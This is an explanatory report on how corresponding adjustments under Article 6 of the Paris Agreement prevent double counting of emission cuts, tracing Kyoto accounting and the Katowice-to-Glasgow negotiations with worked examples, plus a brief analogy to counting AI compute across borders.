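# Corresponding adjustments under Article 6 of the Paris Agreement, and what they teach about counting AI compute across borders

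## How an emission cut can be counted twice, and how the Kyoto Protocol prevented it

A corresponding adjustment is a pair of bookkeeping entries that two countries make when one pays for a cut in greenhouse gas emissions in the other. The country where the cut happened adds the sold tonnes to its reported emissions, and the country that counts them towards its own climate target subtracts the same number. Both entries come from Article 6 of the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty. Without them, both countries could report the same tonnes as their own progress.

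The Parties to the Paris Agreement are states and the European Union. They aim to hold global warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. Each Party writes its own climate target or plan, called a nationally determined contribution (NDC), and the treaty does not allot emissions to any Party. Each Party submits a new NDC every five years and reports regularly on its progress. Where an NDC limits emissions across the whole economy, the obvious measure of progress is the national inventory, the Party's own estimate of the greenhouse gases that its power stations, factories, farms and landfills emit each year and that its forests and soils absorb.

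*Double Claiming and Corresponding Adjustments* (Streck, Bouchon and colleagues, 2023), a study from the consultancy Climate Focus, distinguishes measuring emissions from accounting for them. An inventory measures emissions, in the simplest case by multiplying an activity, such as tonnes of coal burned, by an emission factor, such as tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of coal. Accounting then compares the result with a target, under rules the Parties have agreed. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's inventory guidelines generally assign an emission to the country where the gas enters the atmosphere, and the calculation does not record who paid for the boiler that burned the coal.

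### One factory, two claims

Suppose countries A and B each emit 50 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and each has promised to cut that to 49 million. B's government pays for new kilns at a cement factory in A, and the factory's emissions fall by a million tonnes a year. A's inventory drops to 49 million tonnes, because less fuel burns on its territory. B's inventory is still 50 million, but B subtracts the million tonnes it paid for and also gets 49 million. Both governments announce that they have met their targets, but together they emit 99 million tonnes, and their targets add up to 98 million.

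A has done nothing dishonest. It claims the cut automatically, because its inventory shows the lower figure whether or not anyone in its government has heard of the factory. To give up the claim, A would have to deliberately record an entry that cancels it.

The measured cut is called a mitigation outcome. It is usually expressed in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, which puts all greenhouse gases on one scale. A certificate for one such tonne is called a unit or a credit. *Double counting and the Paris Agreement rulebook* (Schneider, Duan and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple test for any trade in these outcomes: it should not lead to higher total emissions than if each country had met its target on its own. The deal between A and B fails this test because it makes total emissions a million tonnes a year higher.

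### Double issuance, double use and double claiming

The factory example shows only one way a cut can be counted twice. *Addressing the risk of double counting emission reductions under the UNFCCC* (Schneider, Kollmuss and Lazarus, 2014), a working paper for the Swiss environment office, classifies the others. The UNFCCC is the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, the parent treaty of both the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement, and its secretariat uses the same initials. Three of the paper's categories concern emissions.

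| Form | What goes wrong | Example | Can a registry alone stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double issuance | Two units exist for one cut | A developer registers the same project with two crediting programmes | No |
| Double use | Someone counts one unit twice | A country uses the same unit towards its targets in two different years | Yes, if it covers every account |
| Double claiming | The host's lower inventory and the buyer's unit both count one cut | B pays for the factory in A | No |

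They also describe a "double purpose", in which a country buys a unit for its emission target and reports the same money as climate aid. That may be bad faith towards the recipient, but it does not directly change global emissions.

A registry is an electronic ledger of who holds which unit. It can stop double use if the ledger, or a system linking several ledgers, covers every account where the unit might appear and locks the unit once it has been used. Double issuance is harder to prevent because a registry doesn't track the cuts behind the units. If a project hands out efficient light bulbs, the household, the energy company that distributed them and the manufacturer could each ask for credit for the same cut. If all three succeed, a registry will show three units with different serial numbers and no sign of duplication. Detecting this requires comparing the projects themselves, so several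 voluntary crediting programmes ask for a project's exact location, require its owners to attest that they have sought no credit elsewhere, and check other programmes' records before issuing units.

A registry alone does not prevent double claiming. It can correctly record a unit's transfer from A's account to B's, but A's inventory is still a million tonnes lower. Schneider and colleagues argued in their 2014 paper that tracking makes double counting easier to spot, but that only accounting rules, which set what each country adds or subtracts, keep two countries from claiming the same cut. They were responding to a common view in the negotiations at the time that consistent tracking of units was the crucial safeguard. Streck and colleagues make a slightly different distinction. They treat double issuance and double use as failures within one system, which programme rules and sound registries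 can handle together, and double claiming as an overlap between two systems, which is much harder to regulate.

A double claim also needs more to go wrong than one might expect. Streck and colleagues, who take the list from earlier work by Schneider, give five conditions that must all hold:

- the cut falls within the scope of the host country's target;
- it shows up in the host's inventory;
- a unit that stands for the same cut goes abroad;
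- the host makes no adjustment for it;
- the buyer uses the unit towards a target of its own.

Even the condition about the inventory can fail. A plant that makes nitric acid may install equipment to destroy nitrous oxide, a strong greenhouse gas. If the national statisticians estimate those emissions with a standard factor per tonne of acid, the inventory will not show the cut, and the host country will have nothing to claim. A treaty can intervene at each of the conditions. The Kyoto Protocol intervened at two, using one method for trades between rich countries and another for credits from poor countries.

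### Kyoto's fixed allowances

Governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, and it took effect in 2005. It set binding emission targets only for developed countries, with a first "commitment period" from 2008 to 2012. The targets were relative to each country's emissions in a base year, normally 1990, and ranged from a cut of 8 per cent for most European countries to an increase of 10 per cent for Iceland.

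The accounting rules turned those percentages into a quantity. Under the UNFCCC's *Modalities for the accounting of assigned amounts under Article 7, paragraph 4*, a country's "assigned amount" was its permitted percentage of base-year emissions, multiplied by five for the five years. A country that had emitted 100 million tonnes in 1990 and had to cut by 8 per cent thus received

0.92 × 100 million × 5 = 460 million tonnes

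for the whole period. Expert reviewers examined the calculation, the secretariat entered the result in its database, and from then on the figure stayed fixed. The country then issued 460 million assigned amount units in its national registry, each of them an allowance to emit one tonne. Every unit carried a serial number that identified the commitment period, the issuing country, the type of unit and the unit itself.

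After the period each country had to "retire" enough units to cover its emissions, which meant moving them into an account that they could never leave. Leaving forests and cancelled units aside, a country complied if

emissions over the period ≤ initial assigned amount + units acquired − units transferred.

Under this system, countries A and B in the cement factory example each start with 460 million units. The new kilns save a million tonnes a year, or 5 million over the period, and B receives 5 million of A's units in return for its money. A is left with 455 million and B has 465 million, so the total is still 920 million. A's inventory is 5 million tonnes lower because of the factory, but its allowance has shrunk by the same amount, so the kilns bring A no nearer to its target. B can now emit 5 million tonnes more. The transfer moves the claim to the emission cut from A to B without anyone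 having to alter either country's inventory.

Kyoto had a version of this for single projects, called joint implementation, in which one developed country invested in a project in another and received credits in return. To issue each credit, the host country's registry had to convert an existing allowance. It changed the part of the serial number that gave the type, added a project number and left the rest unchanged. Each credit therefore used up an allowance, so no tonne could have both.

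A government could be tempted to raise money by selling too many units early in the period, leaving itself short at the end. The UNFCCC's 2008 *Kyoto Protocol Reference Manual on Accounting of Emissions and Assigned Amount* describes the remedy: every seller had to keep a minimum balance of units, called the commitment period reserve, in its registry at all times. Buyers were supposed to make a significant part of the effort at home, but the Parties had not said how large a part by the time the manual came out.

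The system depended on accurate emissions figures, since a country that under-reported its emissions would have spare allowances. Review teams checked the inventories every year. If a country did not correct a faulty estimate, the reviewers could recommend a cautious substitute, which was always lower for the base year, to avoid inflating the country's allowance, and higher for 2008 to 2012.

### How the International Transaction Log checked a transfer

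The 38 governments with Kyoto targets each set up a national registry, according to the UNFCCC's *Registry Systems under the Kyoto Protocol*. Under the rules, a unit could be held in only one account in one registry at a time. The separate registries could not guarantee this on their own, so the secretariat ran a central system, the International Transaction Log, and every transfer between registries had to pass through it. The sale from A to B would have gone as follows.

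1. A's registry sent the log a proposal with the serial numbers of the units, the accounts at both ends and the type of transaction.
2. The log ran its automated checks. Some were technical, such as whether the message was authentic and less than 24 hours old. Most applied the accounting rules. Did A's registry really hold these units? Had anyone already retired or cancelled them? Did they also appear in another registry? Were both countries eligible to trade, and would the sale push A below its reserve?
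3. If the proposal passed, the log marked the units as unavailable for any other transaction and forwarded the proposal to B's registry, which accepted or rejected it.
4. The log relayed the answer. A's registry then removed the units, B's registry entered them, and both confirmed. Only then did the log release the units for further trade.

If a check failed, the log returned a code for the rule that had been broken, and A's registry had to terminate the transaction. If the registry went ahead anyway, the units did not count towards any target until the country had corrected the problem, and the log rejected every further transaction with them.

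The 2014 paper distinguishes rules that prevent double counting from rules that leave countries to find it afterwards and cancel the surplus. The log belongs with the preventive rules. Because the fixed allowances had already dealt with double claiming, the log only had to ensure that no allowance existed twice or was used twice, which a computer can check from serial numbers. It did not check transfers between two holding accounts in the same country, because those left the national total unchanged, and it neither could nor needed to check whether a cement factory had new kilns.

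### Credits from countries without targets

Developing countries had no Kyoto targets and therefore no allowances to sell. They took part through the Clean Development Mechanism, which let projects such as a wind farm or a landfill that captured its methane earn credits. Developed countries could buy these credits and add them to their assigned amounts.

Suppose B buys 5 million credits from a project in country C, which has no target. B's allowance rises from 460 to 465 million tonnes, and no other country's falls. According to the manual, trade in allowances only redistributes the total among developed countries, whereas these credits enlarge it. There is still no double claim between national targets, because C has no target to count its cut towards and only B claims it. B emits 5 million tonnes more than it otherwise could, C emits 5 million less, and the atmosphere is no worse off.

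That holds only if C's cut is real. If the kilns in A save nothing, A has still given up 5 million allowances and must make up the tonnes elsewhere, as long as its target is tight enough to constrain its emissions. If the project in C saves nothing, nobody makes up the difference and world emissions rise. The Clean Development Mechanism therefore required extensive checks. Independent auditors had to validate each project and verify its results, the developer had to show that the cut was "additional" (that it would not have happened without the project), and an international Executive Board decided whether to issue credits. For these projects, Kyoto relied on checks instead of a second bookkeeping entry.

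A cut could also be counted twice if it happened in a different country from the project. A wind farm in C, for example, might sell power to a neighbouring country, whose coal plants would then burn less. If that neighbour had a target, its inventory would fall while B counted the credits, so both would claim the same cut even though C had no target. The mechanism's rules closed the most likely gaps. Biofuel exports to countries with Kyoto targets earned no credits. When projects calculated the local grid's emissions, they had to treat electricity imported from those countries as emission-free, so they gained nothing by displacing it.

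Those rules covered only Kyoto targets. Schneider and colleagues give the example of the Southern African Power Pool, an electricity system shared by nine countries. As of 2014, only South Africa had pledged a limit on its emissions under the UNFCCC, and it also burned most of the coal. A new renewable plant in one of the other eight countries would mostly have reduced South Africa's emissions. South Africa could then have counted the reductions towards its pledge while a foreign buyer counted credits for the same reductions.

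### When every Party has a target

Under the Cancun Agreements of 2010, South Africa and other developing countries also made pledges for 2020, outside the Kyoto system. By the time of the 2014 paper, 58 countries had economy-wide pledges and accounted for about 75 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide emissions. The countries with targets in Kyoto's second period, from 2013 to 2020, produced only about 14 per cent of greenhouse gas emissions. A developing country with a pledge could now sell credits and still count the lower emissions in its inventory towards that pledge, and the reporting rules gave it nowhere to record the sales. Schneider and colleagues cite estimates that between 0.4 billion and more than 1 billion tonnes could be double counted by 2020.

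Under the Paris Agreement, every Party has an NDC, so any country that sells credits could also count the same emission cuts toward its own target. Kyoto could leave the host country's account alone when the host had no target, which was usually the case, but that reason no longer applies.

Returning to fixed allowances for everyone would have solved this, but allowances need targets that convert into tonnes over a common period, and the targets in NDCs often do not convert this way. Schneider and colleagues (2019) found that many Parties had set limits on emissions, while others had promised a share of renewable energy or described policies without numbers. Some NDCs left out whole sectors or gases, and some depended on foreign support. Most targets were for a single year, usually 2030 and sometimes 2025, but a few covered a span such as 2021 to 2030. Some Parties had promised to stay a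 certain percentage below "business as usual" without working out what that would be, so they could not calculate how many tonnes they could sell. The inventories are uneven as well. Streck and colleagues cite research finding that more than half of 133 developing countries were struggling to measure their emissions accurately.

The 2014 paper set out three ways to account for units when sellers also have targets. Countries could record every sale in both the seller's and the buyer's accounts. They could refuse to issue internationally usable units for any cut that falls within the host's own target. Or they could issue such units but bar buyers from using them towards a target, leaving them for voluntary purposes. Any of the three prevents double claiming, but only if every country chooses the same one. If a seller leaves its account unchanged because it assumes the buyer won't count the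 units, while the buyer counts them because it assumes the seller has adjusted its account, both will claim the same cut in good faith.

Article 6 records each transfer in both the seller's and the buyer's accounts. Because most Parties have no stock of allowances to draw on, the entries adjust reported emissions, raising the seller's and lowering the buyer's.

AI compute, the processing capacity of the specialized chips that train and run artificial intelligence, can also be counted twice or left out. The chips may be in one country while a company in another rents them. If the first country counts all chips on its territory and the second counts all chips its companies use, both totals include the rented chips. If the first excludes chips rented to foreigners and the second excludes chips located abroad, neither total includes them.

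## The dispute over who must adjust, 2015 to 2019

When governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, they named the corresponding adjustment but did not describe it. Article 6.2 lets Parties use internationally transferred mitigation outcomes (ITMOs) towards their NDCs, but requires them to avoid double counting. An ITMO is a mitigation outcome that a Party has authorized for use by another Party or for another international purpose. In paragraph 36 of UNFCCC decision 1/CP.21, which accompanied the treaty, governments asked their technical advisers to write guidance on avoiding double counting "on the basis of a corresponding adjustment by Parties" for emissions and removals "covered by their nationally determined contributions".

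Those last words can be read in at least two ways. They may identify the total that a country has to adjust, or they may require a seller to adjust only for cuts inside its NDC. The paragraph also leaves open when a country adjusts, and whether it changes its target or its emissions figure. It was also unclear how the adjustment would apply to the new UN-supervised crediting mechanism set up by Article 6.4. Article 6.5 forbids a host country to count a reduction from that mechanism towards its NDC if another Party counts it, but gives no bookkeeping method.

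Müller and Michaelowa (2019), in *How to operationalize accounting under Article 6 market mechanisms*, attribute this to "constructive ambiguity," meaning that governments could agree on Article 6 only because its wording allowed contradictory interpretations. They were then supposed to choose between those interpretations by the climate conference in Katowice, Poland, in December 2018.

### What Katowice settled

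At Katowice the Parties adopted most of the "rulebook" for the Paris Agreement, including the rules for reporting. Paragraph 77(d) of UNFCCC decision 18/CMA.1 applies to any Party that uses ITMOs towards its NDC or authorizes mitigation outcomes for other international purposes. Such a Party must report the yearly emissions and removals that its NDC covers, and an "emissions balance":

emissions balance = emissions covered by the NDC + ITMOs "first-transferred/transferred" − ITMOs "used/acquired".

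The decision itself contains the slashes because negotiators had not chosen between two systems. Suppose A sells 10 million tonnes to B, and B resells them to D, which uses them. If only first transfers and uses count, A adds 10 million, D subtracts 10 million, and B makes no entry. If every transfer and acquisition counts, B also subtracts 10 million when it buys and adds 10 million when it resells. Both systems give the same result once D has used the units. But if B still holds them when its NDC period ends, only the second system has lowered B's balance.

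Even this formula was provisional. In a companion text, the UNFCCC's *Preparations for the implementation of the Paris Agreement* (2018), the Parties recorded that they could not reach consensus on Article 6 and that reporting under paragraph 77(d) was "without prejudice" to the outcome. They had a reporting requirement but had not agreed which sales it covered.

Hood (2019), in *Completing the Paris 'Rulebook'*, describes considerable progress at Katowice, where negotiators went from a range of concepts to a nearly complete text with a few disputed passages. Those passages still prevented any substantive decision on Article 6. Some had little to do with the adjustment, such as those on whether old Kyoto credits should carry over and whether a share of all transfers should fund adaptation in developing countries. The disputes over the adjustment itself were harder to settle, because each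 answer changed what a country could sell and still meet its target.

### Adjusting the target or the emissions

A draft from the middle of the Katowice conference, the UNFCCC's *Matters relating to Article 6 of the Paris Agreement*, offers four places to make the entry:

- the emissions level that the NDC permits, which falls when a country sells and rises when it uses what it has bought;
- the country's reported emissions, which move the other way;
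- a separate "buffer registry", which starts at zero and keeps a running balance of sales and purchases;
- the total quantity of emission reductions the country has achieved, from which it subtracts what it sells.

Most of the argument concerned the first two. Müller and Michaelowa call them "target-based" and "tally-based". The tally is the final emissions figure that a country compares with its target. They test both on two kingdoms from Tolkien's Middle-earth. Rohan would emit 50 units without any climate policy, has a target of 40 and emits 30. Gondor would emit 100, has a target of 80 and emits 90. Gondor buys Rohan's 10 spare units to cover its own shortfall of 10.

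| Method | Rohan: target / tally | Gondor: target / tally | Both: targets / tallies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the sale | 40 / 30 | 80 / 90 | 120 / 120 |
| Both adjust targets | 30 / 30 | 90 / 90 | 120 / 120 |
| Both adjust tallies | 40 / 40 | 80 / 80 | 120 / 120 |
| Rohan adjusts its target, Gondor its tally | 30 / 30 | 80 / 80 | 110 / 110 |
| Rohan adjusts its tally, Gondor its target | 40 / 40 | 90 / 90 | 130 / 130 |

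If both kingdoms use the same method, both meet their targets exactly and the totals stay at 120. The two methods give the same result for any numbers. For a seller with emissions E, target T and sales x, the tally-based test is E + x ≤ T and the target-based test is E ≤ T − x, which is the same inequality. The buyer's two tests are also equivalent.

For that reason the mixed rows don't contain a double claim either. Rohan still has to do without the 10 units it sold, and the two kingdoms together still emit 120, but the reported totals are wrong. In the fourth row, Gondor subtracts 10 units of emissions that no one else adds, so the pair seems to have emitted 110. In the last row, the targets add up to 130, as if the kingdoms had promised less than they did. Müller and Michaelowa treat both as failures of integrity and conclude that buyer and seller must use the same method. Otherwise, adding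 up national reports would give wrong global totals, even if every country had handled its own account correctly.

Neither method checks whether a target requires any cuts. If Rohan's target were 60, above the 50 it would emit without any policy, it could cut 20 units, sell 30, and still comply, because its adjusted tally would be the 30 it emits plus the 30 it sold, or 60. Negotiators call the extra 10 units "hot air". Müller and Michaelowa would limit sales to cuts that go beyond the target, and would allow sales only where the target is below the no-policy level. They admit that this level is hard to establish.

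The target-based option in the Katowice draft offered a partial answer. A Party would convert its NDC into a fixed number of units, much as Kyoto did with its allowances. If the NDC allowed more than the Party's recent average emissions, the Party could use the difference only domestically. For example, a Party allowed 60 million tonnes a year under a ten-year NDC would have 600 million units. If its recent emissions averaged 50 million tonnes a year, it could not transfer 100 million of those units abroad.

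Adjusting a country's target required a national emissions budget, which many NDCs did not contain. The published target stayed the same if the country adjusted its emissions instead. Müller and Michaelowa expected this second method to prevail because hardly anyone had contested it at Katowice, and countries chose it at the Glasgow conference in 2021.

### Brazil and the UN-run mechanism

Countries disagreed over whether Article 6.4 required the host to make an entry at all. Brazil regarded the new mechanism as an improved version of the Clean Development Mechanism, under which hosts had made no entry. Slides from the European Capacity Building Initiative present the case for keeping it that way. They trace Article 6.4 to a Brazilian proposal for a "CDM+" and a joint proposal by Brazil and the EU in Paris. The mechanism was meant to encourage voluntary action by private companies, through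 projects that would not have happened without Article 6. According to the slides, a late EU submission at talks in Bonn in June 2019 would have turned it into something like joint implementation, the Kyoto scheme in which every credit used up one of the host's allowances. This would have given governments a "perverse incentive" not to authorize projects.

Hood describes two further arguments on this side. Because a central UN registry would issue the credits, and not the host government, some Parties proposed that countries should adjust only for trades made after the credits first left that registry. Some also argued that a privately run project the government had not planned as part of its NDC goes beyond the NDC, so the host would be giving up nothing it had promised.

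This had support in the 2015 decision. In paragraph 37, governments said that the mechanism should credit only reductions "additional to any that would otherwise occur" and should draw on experience with existing mechanisms.

The reply was that a privately owned project still lowers the national inventory. Hood illustrates it with a host whose target is 5 per cent below business as usual. National policies cut its emissions by 5 million tonnes, and foreign-backed projects cut them by another 6 million. A cautious calculation gives the projects only 4 million credits, which another Party uses. The host's inventory is then 5 million tonnes below its target. Those figures fit a country with business-as-usual emissions of 120 million tonnes and a target of 114 million:

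| Host's position (million tonnes) | Emissions counted | Compared with the target of 114 |
|---|---|---|
| National policies only | 115 | 1 above |
| Policies and projects, no adjustment | 109 | 5 below |
| Policies and projects, 4 added back | 113 | 1 below |

Every tonne from these projects may be additional in Brazil's sense, yet the host would have missed its target with national policies alone. Without an adjustment, it has 5 million tonnes of room under its target, but the buyer also counts 4 million of those tonnes. The host could drop some of its own policies, let emissions rise by 4 million tonnes and still report meeting its target.

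The dispute depends on what "additional" means. A cut can be additional to what would have happened without the project and still help the host meet its target, as long as the host measures progress by its inventory. If Brazil wanted these cuts to fall outside the NDC, the host would have to exclude them when it measured its progress, and adding the sold tonnes back to its emissions total does that. The proposal to adjust only later trades would not exclude them, because a resale transfers the claim from the first buyer to a second without changing the host's total.

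Brazil's worry about incentives has more merit. The host in the example can sell its credits and still meet its target because 2 million tonnes of the projects' cuts earned no credits and counted toward that target. If the projects had earned credits for all 6 million, the balance would be 109 + 6 = 115 and the host would miss its target by a million tonnes. A finance ministry that notices this will hesitate to authorize the sale, or will want a higher price. But without the adjustment, the host and the buyer would both count the cuts that were sold, and more emissions would reach the atmosphere.

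One proposed compromise was a grace period before host countries had to adjust. Brazil dropped its demand for one only in the last days of the Glasgow conference, according to Ecosystem Marketplace's *New Carbon Markets Text Shows Progress on Article 6.4* (2021).

The same question arose when the user of a credit was not a country. From 2021, airlines were due to offset growth in their emissions under an International Civil Aviation Organization scheme. Hood cites an estimate that they might need between 1.6 and 3.7 billion tonnes of credits by 2035. If a host counted the cuts behind those credits towards its NDC, it and an airline would both claim them, leading to extra emissions just as if two governments had claimed them. The options in the Katowice draft ranged from requiring hosts to adjust for such uses to banning the uses.

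### Cuts outside the target

The argument made by Brazil's opponents depended on the host country's target covering the project, but many targets leave out some sectors or gases. Hood, using a UNFCCC summary, reports that nearly all NDCs address energy but only about three quarters cover transport, waste, or forests and other land use. Nearly all include carbon dioxide, but a number omit methane and nitrous oxide. A country might therefore sell cuts in landfill methane that appear in its inventory but don't count toward its NDC.

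Those who opposed an adjustment for sectors outside the host's target had a sound technical argument, since only the buyer claims the cut. If the host had to add the sold tonnes to its covered emissions, its balance would rise although nothing in the covered sectors had changed. Some governments had also left sectors out of their targets because they knew too little about them, and hoped that foreign projects would help them collect data and gain experience.

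Their opponents worried less about the current sale than about the next NDC. Suppose a country's landfills would normally emit 20 million tonnes a year. A project cuts this to 16 million, and the country sells the entire 4 million tonne reduction. The rest of its economy exactly meets its target. How much does the country have to make up?

- With landfills outside the NDC and no adjustment, nothing.
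- With landfills inside the NDC, under a limit of 18 million, it has to make up 2 million. The landfills emit 16 million, and the 4 million it sold bring the count to 20 million.
- With landfills outside the NDC and an adjustment for every sale, it has to make up the full 4 million.

If cuts outside the country's target need no adjustment, the country is better off leaving landfills out of the target. At a price of 20 dollars a tonne, including them would mean either losing 40 million dollars a year in sales or paying to cut 2 million tonnes elsewhere. If every sale needs an adjustment, including the landfills halves the shortfall. The country can also avoid the shortfall by rejecting the project, which would be a loss if the project was a good one.

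Paragraph 31 of the 2015 decision strengthens the first of these incentives. It says that Parties should "strive to include" all categories of emissions in their NDCs, explain any that they exclude, and keep a category in once they have included it. A government that earns money from an uncovered sector thus has a reason not to add that sector to its NDC, since it could not easily remove it later.

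Hood also mentions a concern about the quality of the credits. Like Kyoto hosts that had no target, a country that sells cuts from outside its NDC without adjusting loses nothing if the cuts are not real, so it has less reason to check the project first.

The choice between adjusting targets and adjusting emissions tallies starts to matter when a cut is made outside the host's NDC. Under the target-based method, a buyer that uses such a cut raises its own target. The host then either lowers its target, which never covered the cut, or leaves it unchanged, and the sum of all targets rises, as it did with Clean Development Mechanism credits under Kyoto. Müller and Michaelowa argue that the tally-based method gives the host a third option: it can add the sold units to a separate tally of its emissions outside the NDC.

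In their example, Rohan sells Gondor 10 units from outside its NDC. Gondor's covered tally falls from 90 to 80. Rohan's covered tally stays at 30, but its uncovered tally rises from 40 to 50. The two kingdoms' total emissions, covered and uncovered, remain at 460. Each sale has two entries, and Rohan's target does not change. A host without an uncovered tally would carry the debt in a buffer registry.

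This works as bookkeeping but changes incentives little, because Rohan has no target for its uncovered emissions and can let that tally rise without limit. Müller and Michaelowa accept that their proposal would not satisfy those who reject outside cuts altogether, and would allow such credits only after strict proof that the cuts were additional.

The Katowice draft had four options for sales of emission cuts made outside a country's NDC: require an adjustment for every cut; require one only from 2026, 2031 or the next NDC period; require none; or ban the sales. A delay would give poorer countries time to collect data, but everyone would still have to sort cuts into those inside and outside an NDC. This is awkward when a single project affects emissions both inside and outside the NDC. If an NDC covers only carbon dioxide, switching from oil to gas cuts emissions inside it, while methane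 leaks from gas wells add emissions outside it. A long-lived project can also start outside an NDC and later be covered as the NDC widens. Hood notes that projects under the Clean Development Mechanism could earn credits for up to 21 years, far longer than an NDC usually lasts.

### Madrid

A year later, at the Madrid conference, the President of the talks tried to settle all of this in one text. The UNFCCC's *Matters relating to Article 6 of the Paris Agreement*, in the version of 14 December 2019, has a single option where the Katowice text had alternatives separated by slashes. Parties would adjust their emissions, not their targets, adding ITMOs at first transfer and subtracting them at use. Hosts would adjust for cuts both inside and outside their NDCs. Credits from the Article 6.4 mechanism would count as ITMOs once they crossed a border, so hosts would adjust for those too. For airline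 offsetting and similar uses, a host would adjust even if the credits never left the country.

The President also tried to reassure governments that feared for their freedom to set their own targets, by saying that the guidance would not infringe on the "nationally determined nature" of NDCs and that no Party would have to update its NDC because of the adjustment. Supporters of the fourth Katowice option, which adjusts the quantity of reductions achieved, were promised further technical work. Other points remained in square brackets, which negotiators use to mark disputed wording. These included a requirement that trading not raise total emissions within or between NDC periods.

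The Parties did not adopt the text. The UNFCCC's *Article 6 Decisions and Documentation* records that they sent the President's drafts back to their technical advisers and acknowledged that the drafts did not reflect a consensus. The pandemic then delayed the next conference, in Glasgow, until November 2021. There the Parties required host countries to adjust for every transfer they authorized, whether or not their NDCs covered the emission cut and whether or not the UN mechanism had issued the credits.

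## The Glasgow rulebook of 2021: authorization, first transfer and adjustment

On 13 November 2021, at the end of the Glasgow conference, the Parties adopted the rules they had failed to agree on in Katowice and Madrid. Decision 2/CMA.3 contains the guidance for trades between countries under Article 6.2, and decision 3/CMA.3 contains the rules for the UN-run mechanism under Article 6.4. "CMA.3" means the third session of the meeting of the Parties to the Paris Agreement. Both texts are in UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties* (2022).

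### Who may take part

The guidance calls an arrangement in which countries trade ITMOs a "cooperative approach". Paragraph 4 of its annex sets the same conditions for sellers and buyers. Each country must

- be a Party to the Paris Agreement;
- have an NDC and maintain it;
- have arrangements for authorizing the use of ITMOs;
- have arrangements for tracking them;
- have submitted the most recent national inventory report required of it;
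- ensure that taking part contributes to its NDC, to its long-term strategy if it has one, and to the goals of the Agreement.

The inventory condition matters most for the accounting, because the adjustment starts from reported emissions and a country without an inventory has no figure to adjust. Most of the other conditions are easy to meet. According to UNFCCC's *Article 6.2 Reference Manual* (2025), a country can show that it is a Party by linking to the UN's treaty database. There is no standard model for authorizing or tracking, so a government can simply name the institution in charge and describe its procedures and their legal basis. Even the inventory condition was loose at first. Until the new inventory reports came with the first biennial transparency reports, due at the end of 2024, a country could refer to the last inventory it had submitted under the UNFCCC.

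Under Kyoto, a central computer rejected any transfer by an ineligible country. Article 6.2 instead requires each country to explain in an "initial report" how it meets the conditions. The country must submit this report by the time it authorizes any ITMOs or, if it considers this practical, with its next biennial transparency report. A government can therefore authorize a sale before reporting that it qualifies.

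### Authorization

Paragraph 1 requires ITMOs to be "real, verified and additional" and to represent emission cuts or removals from 2021 onward. The host must also authorize them by formally stating that other countries or organizations may use them, and for what purpose. It can authorize use towards another Party's NDC, for other international mitigation purposes such as airline offsetting, or for both.

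Country A automatically claims the cement factory's emissions cut. Authorization is the government's consent to give up that claim, and the guidance doesn't require it to consent, even if a foreigner paid for the kilns.

In Glasgow the Parties required each country to file a copy of its authorization but did not say what it had to contain. They added a list at the Baku conference three years later, in UNFCCC's *Guidance on cooperative approaches referred to in Article 6, paragraph 2* (2024). An authorization must now name the countries and companies involved, if known, and give its duration, the permitted uses, the years in which the cuts occur, the methods behind them and the registry that tracks them. It has to state a quantity only "if applicable", so a host could authorize everything a programme produces without first working out how many tonnes it would have to add to its own emissions.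 The Parties also agreed in Baku that later changes to an authorization do not normally affect tonnes the host has already transferred.

Authorization for use towards an NDC does not yet change any country's accounts. If A authorizes 5 million tonnes of emission cuts and the buyer withdraws before the transfer, A makes no adjustment and keeps counting the cuts.

### The event that triggers the adjustment

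The host's obligation to adjust begins with the "first transfer". Which event that is depends on the authorized use:

| Authorized use | What counts as the first transfer |
|---|---|
| Towards an NDC | The first international transfer |
| Other international mitigation purposes | The authorization, the issuance, or the use or cancellation, as the host specifies |
| Either of these | Whichever of the two events comes first (a rule added in Baku) |

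IETA (2024), a business association for emissions trading, points out that a "first transfer" need not involve an actual transfer. Airline offsetting requires this because an airline can buy a credit and cancel it in a registry in the host country, so the unit never crosses a border. If the host adjusted only after an international transfer, it would never adjust for that unit, and both the host and the airline would claim the same emission cut.

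The host's choice among the three events affects how many tonnes it adds to its accounts. Suppose it authorizes a million tonnes that projects have already saved, for use by airlines. If it has specified authorization as the first transfer, it adds the whole million, including any tonnes that no airline ever buys. If it has specified use or cancellation, it adds only what airlines have used, but it has to find out how much that is.

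That may be difficult once the unit has moved to another country's registry. UNFCCC's *Application of First transfer* (2024), slides for a workshop held a month before the Baku conference, presents two solutions: treat the unit's departure as the first transfer, or have someone report its eventual use back to the host. In Baku the Parties made the host responsible for having "robust arrangements" to receive such notices. They also required the host to record the first transfer by the end of the year before it submits the biennial transparency report that covers the end of its NDC period. For an NDC that ends in 2030, that report is due in 2032, so the deadline would normally be 31 December 2031. Read literally, this deadline applies even if an airline still holds the unit then.

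A host may choose different events for different cooperative approaches, but within each one it has to keep to its choice.

### The host adds and the user subtracts

Paragraph 8 says what the two countries do if their NDCs are measured in tonnes. The host adds the ITMOs it has first transferred to the emissions that its NDC covers. The user subtracts the ITMOs it has used. For any country, then,

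emissions balance = emissions covered by the NDC + ITMOs first transferred − ITMOs used.

This is the Katowice formula with the slashed alternatives removed. The Parties chose to count first transfers and uses in the balance, but not the trades in between.

According to the UNFCCC manual, the entries apply to the emissions balance, a separate figure that the country compares with its target. The inventory itself does not change, so it still shows how much greenhouse gas the country emitted.

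Suppose a host country emits 90 million tonnes a year and would have emitted 95 million without a project that a second country paid for. The second country, called the user, emits 60 million tonnes. The host makes a first transfer of the 5 million tonnes of reductions, and the user uses them. The host adds 5 million tonnes to its emissions, giving a balance of 95 million, and the user subtracts 5 million from its own, giving a balance of 55 million. The two balances total 150 million tonnes, which equals the two countries' actual emissions.

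If one or both of them leave out the entry, the figures change:

| Who adjusts (million tonnes) | Host's balance | User's balance | Sum of balances | Real emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 95 | 55 | 150 | 150 |
| Only the user | 90 | 55 | 145 | 150 |
| Only the host | 95 | 60 | 155 | 150 |
| Neither | 90 | 60 | 150 | 150 |

To see which mistake matters for the climate, suppose the host has a target of 95 and the user has a target of 55. If both adjust, both meet their targets exactly.

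When only the user adjusts, both countries count the same cut. The host appears to be 5 million tonnes below its target, so it could drop some other climate policy, let its emissions rise to 95 million tonnes and still report success. The user would also report success, but real emissions would total 155 million tonnes, while the two targets add up to 150 million.

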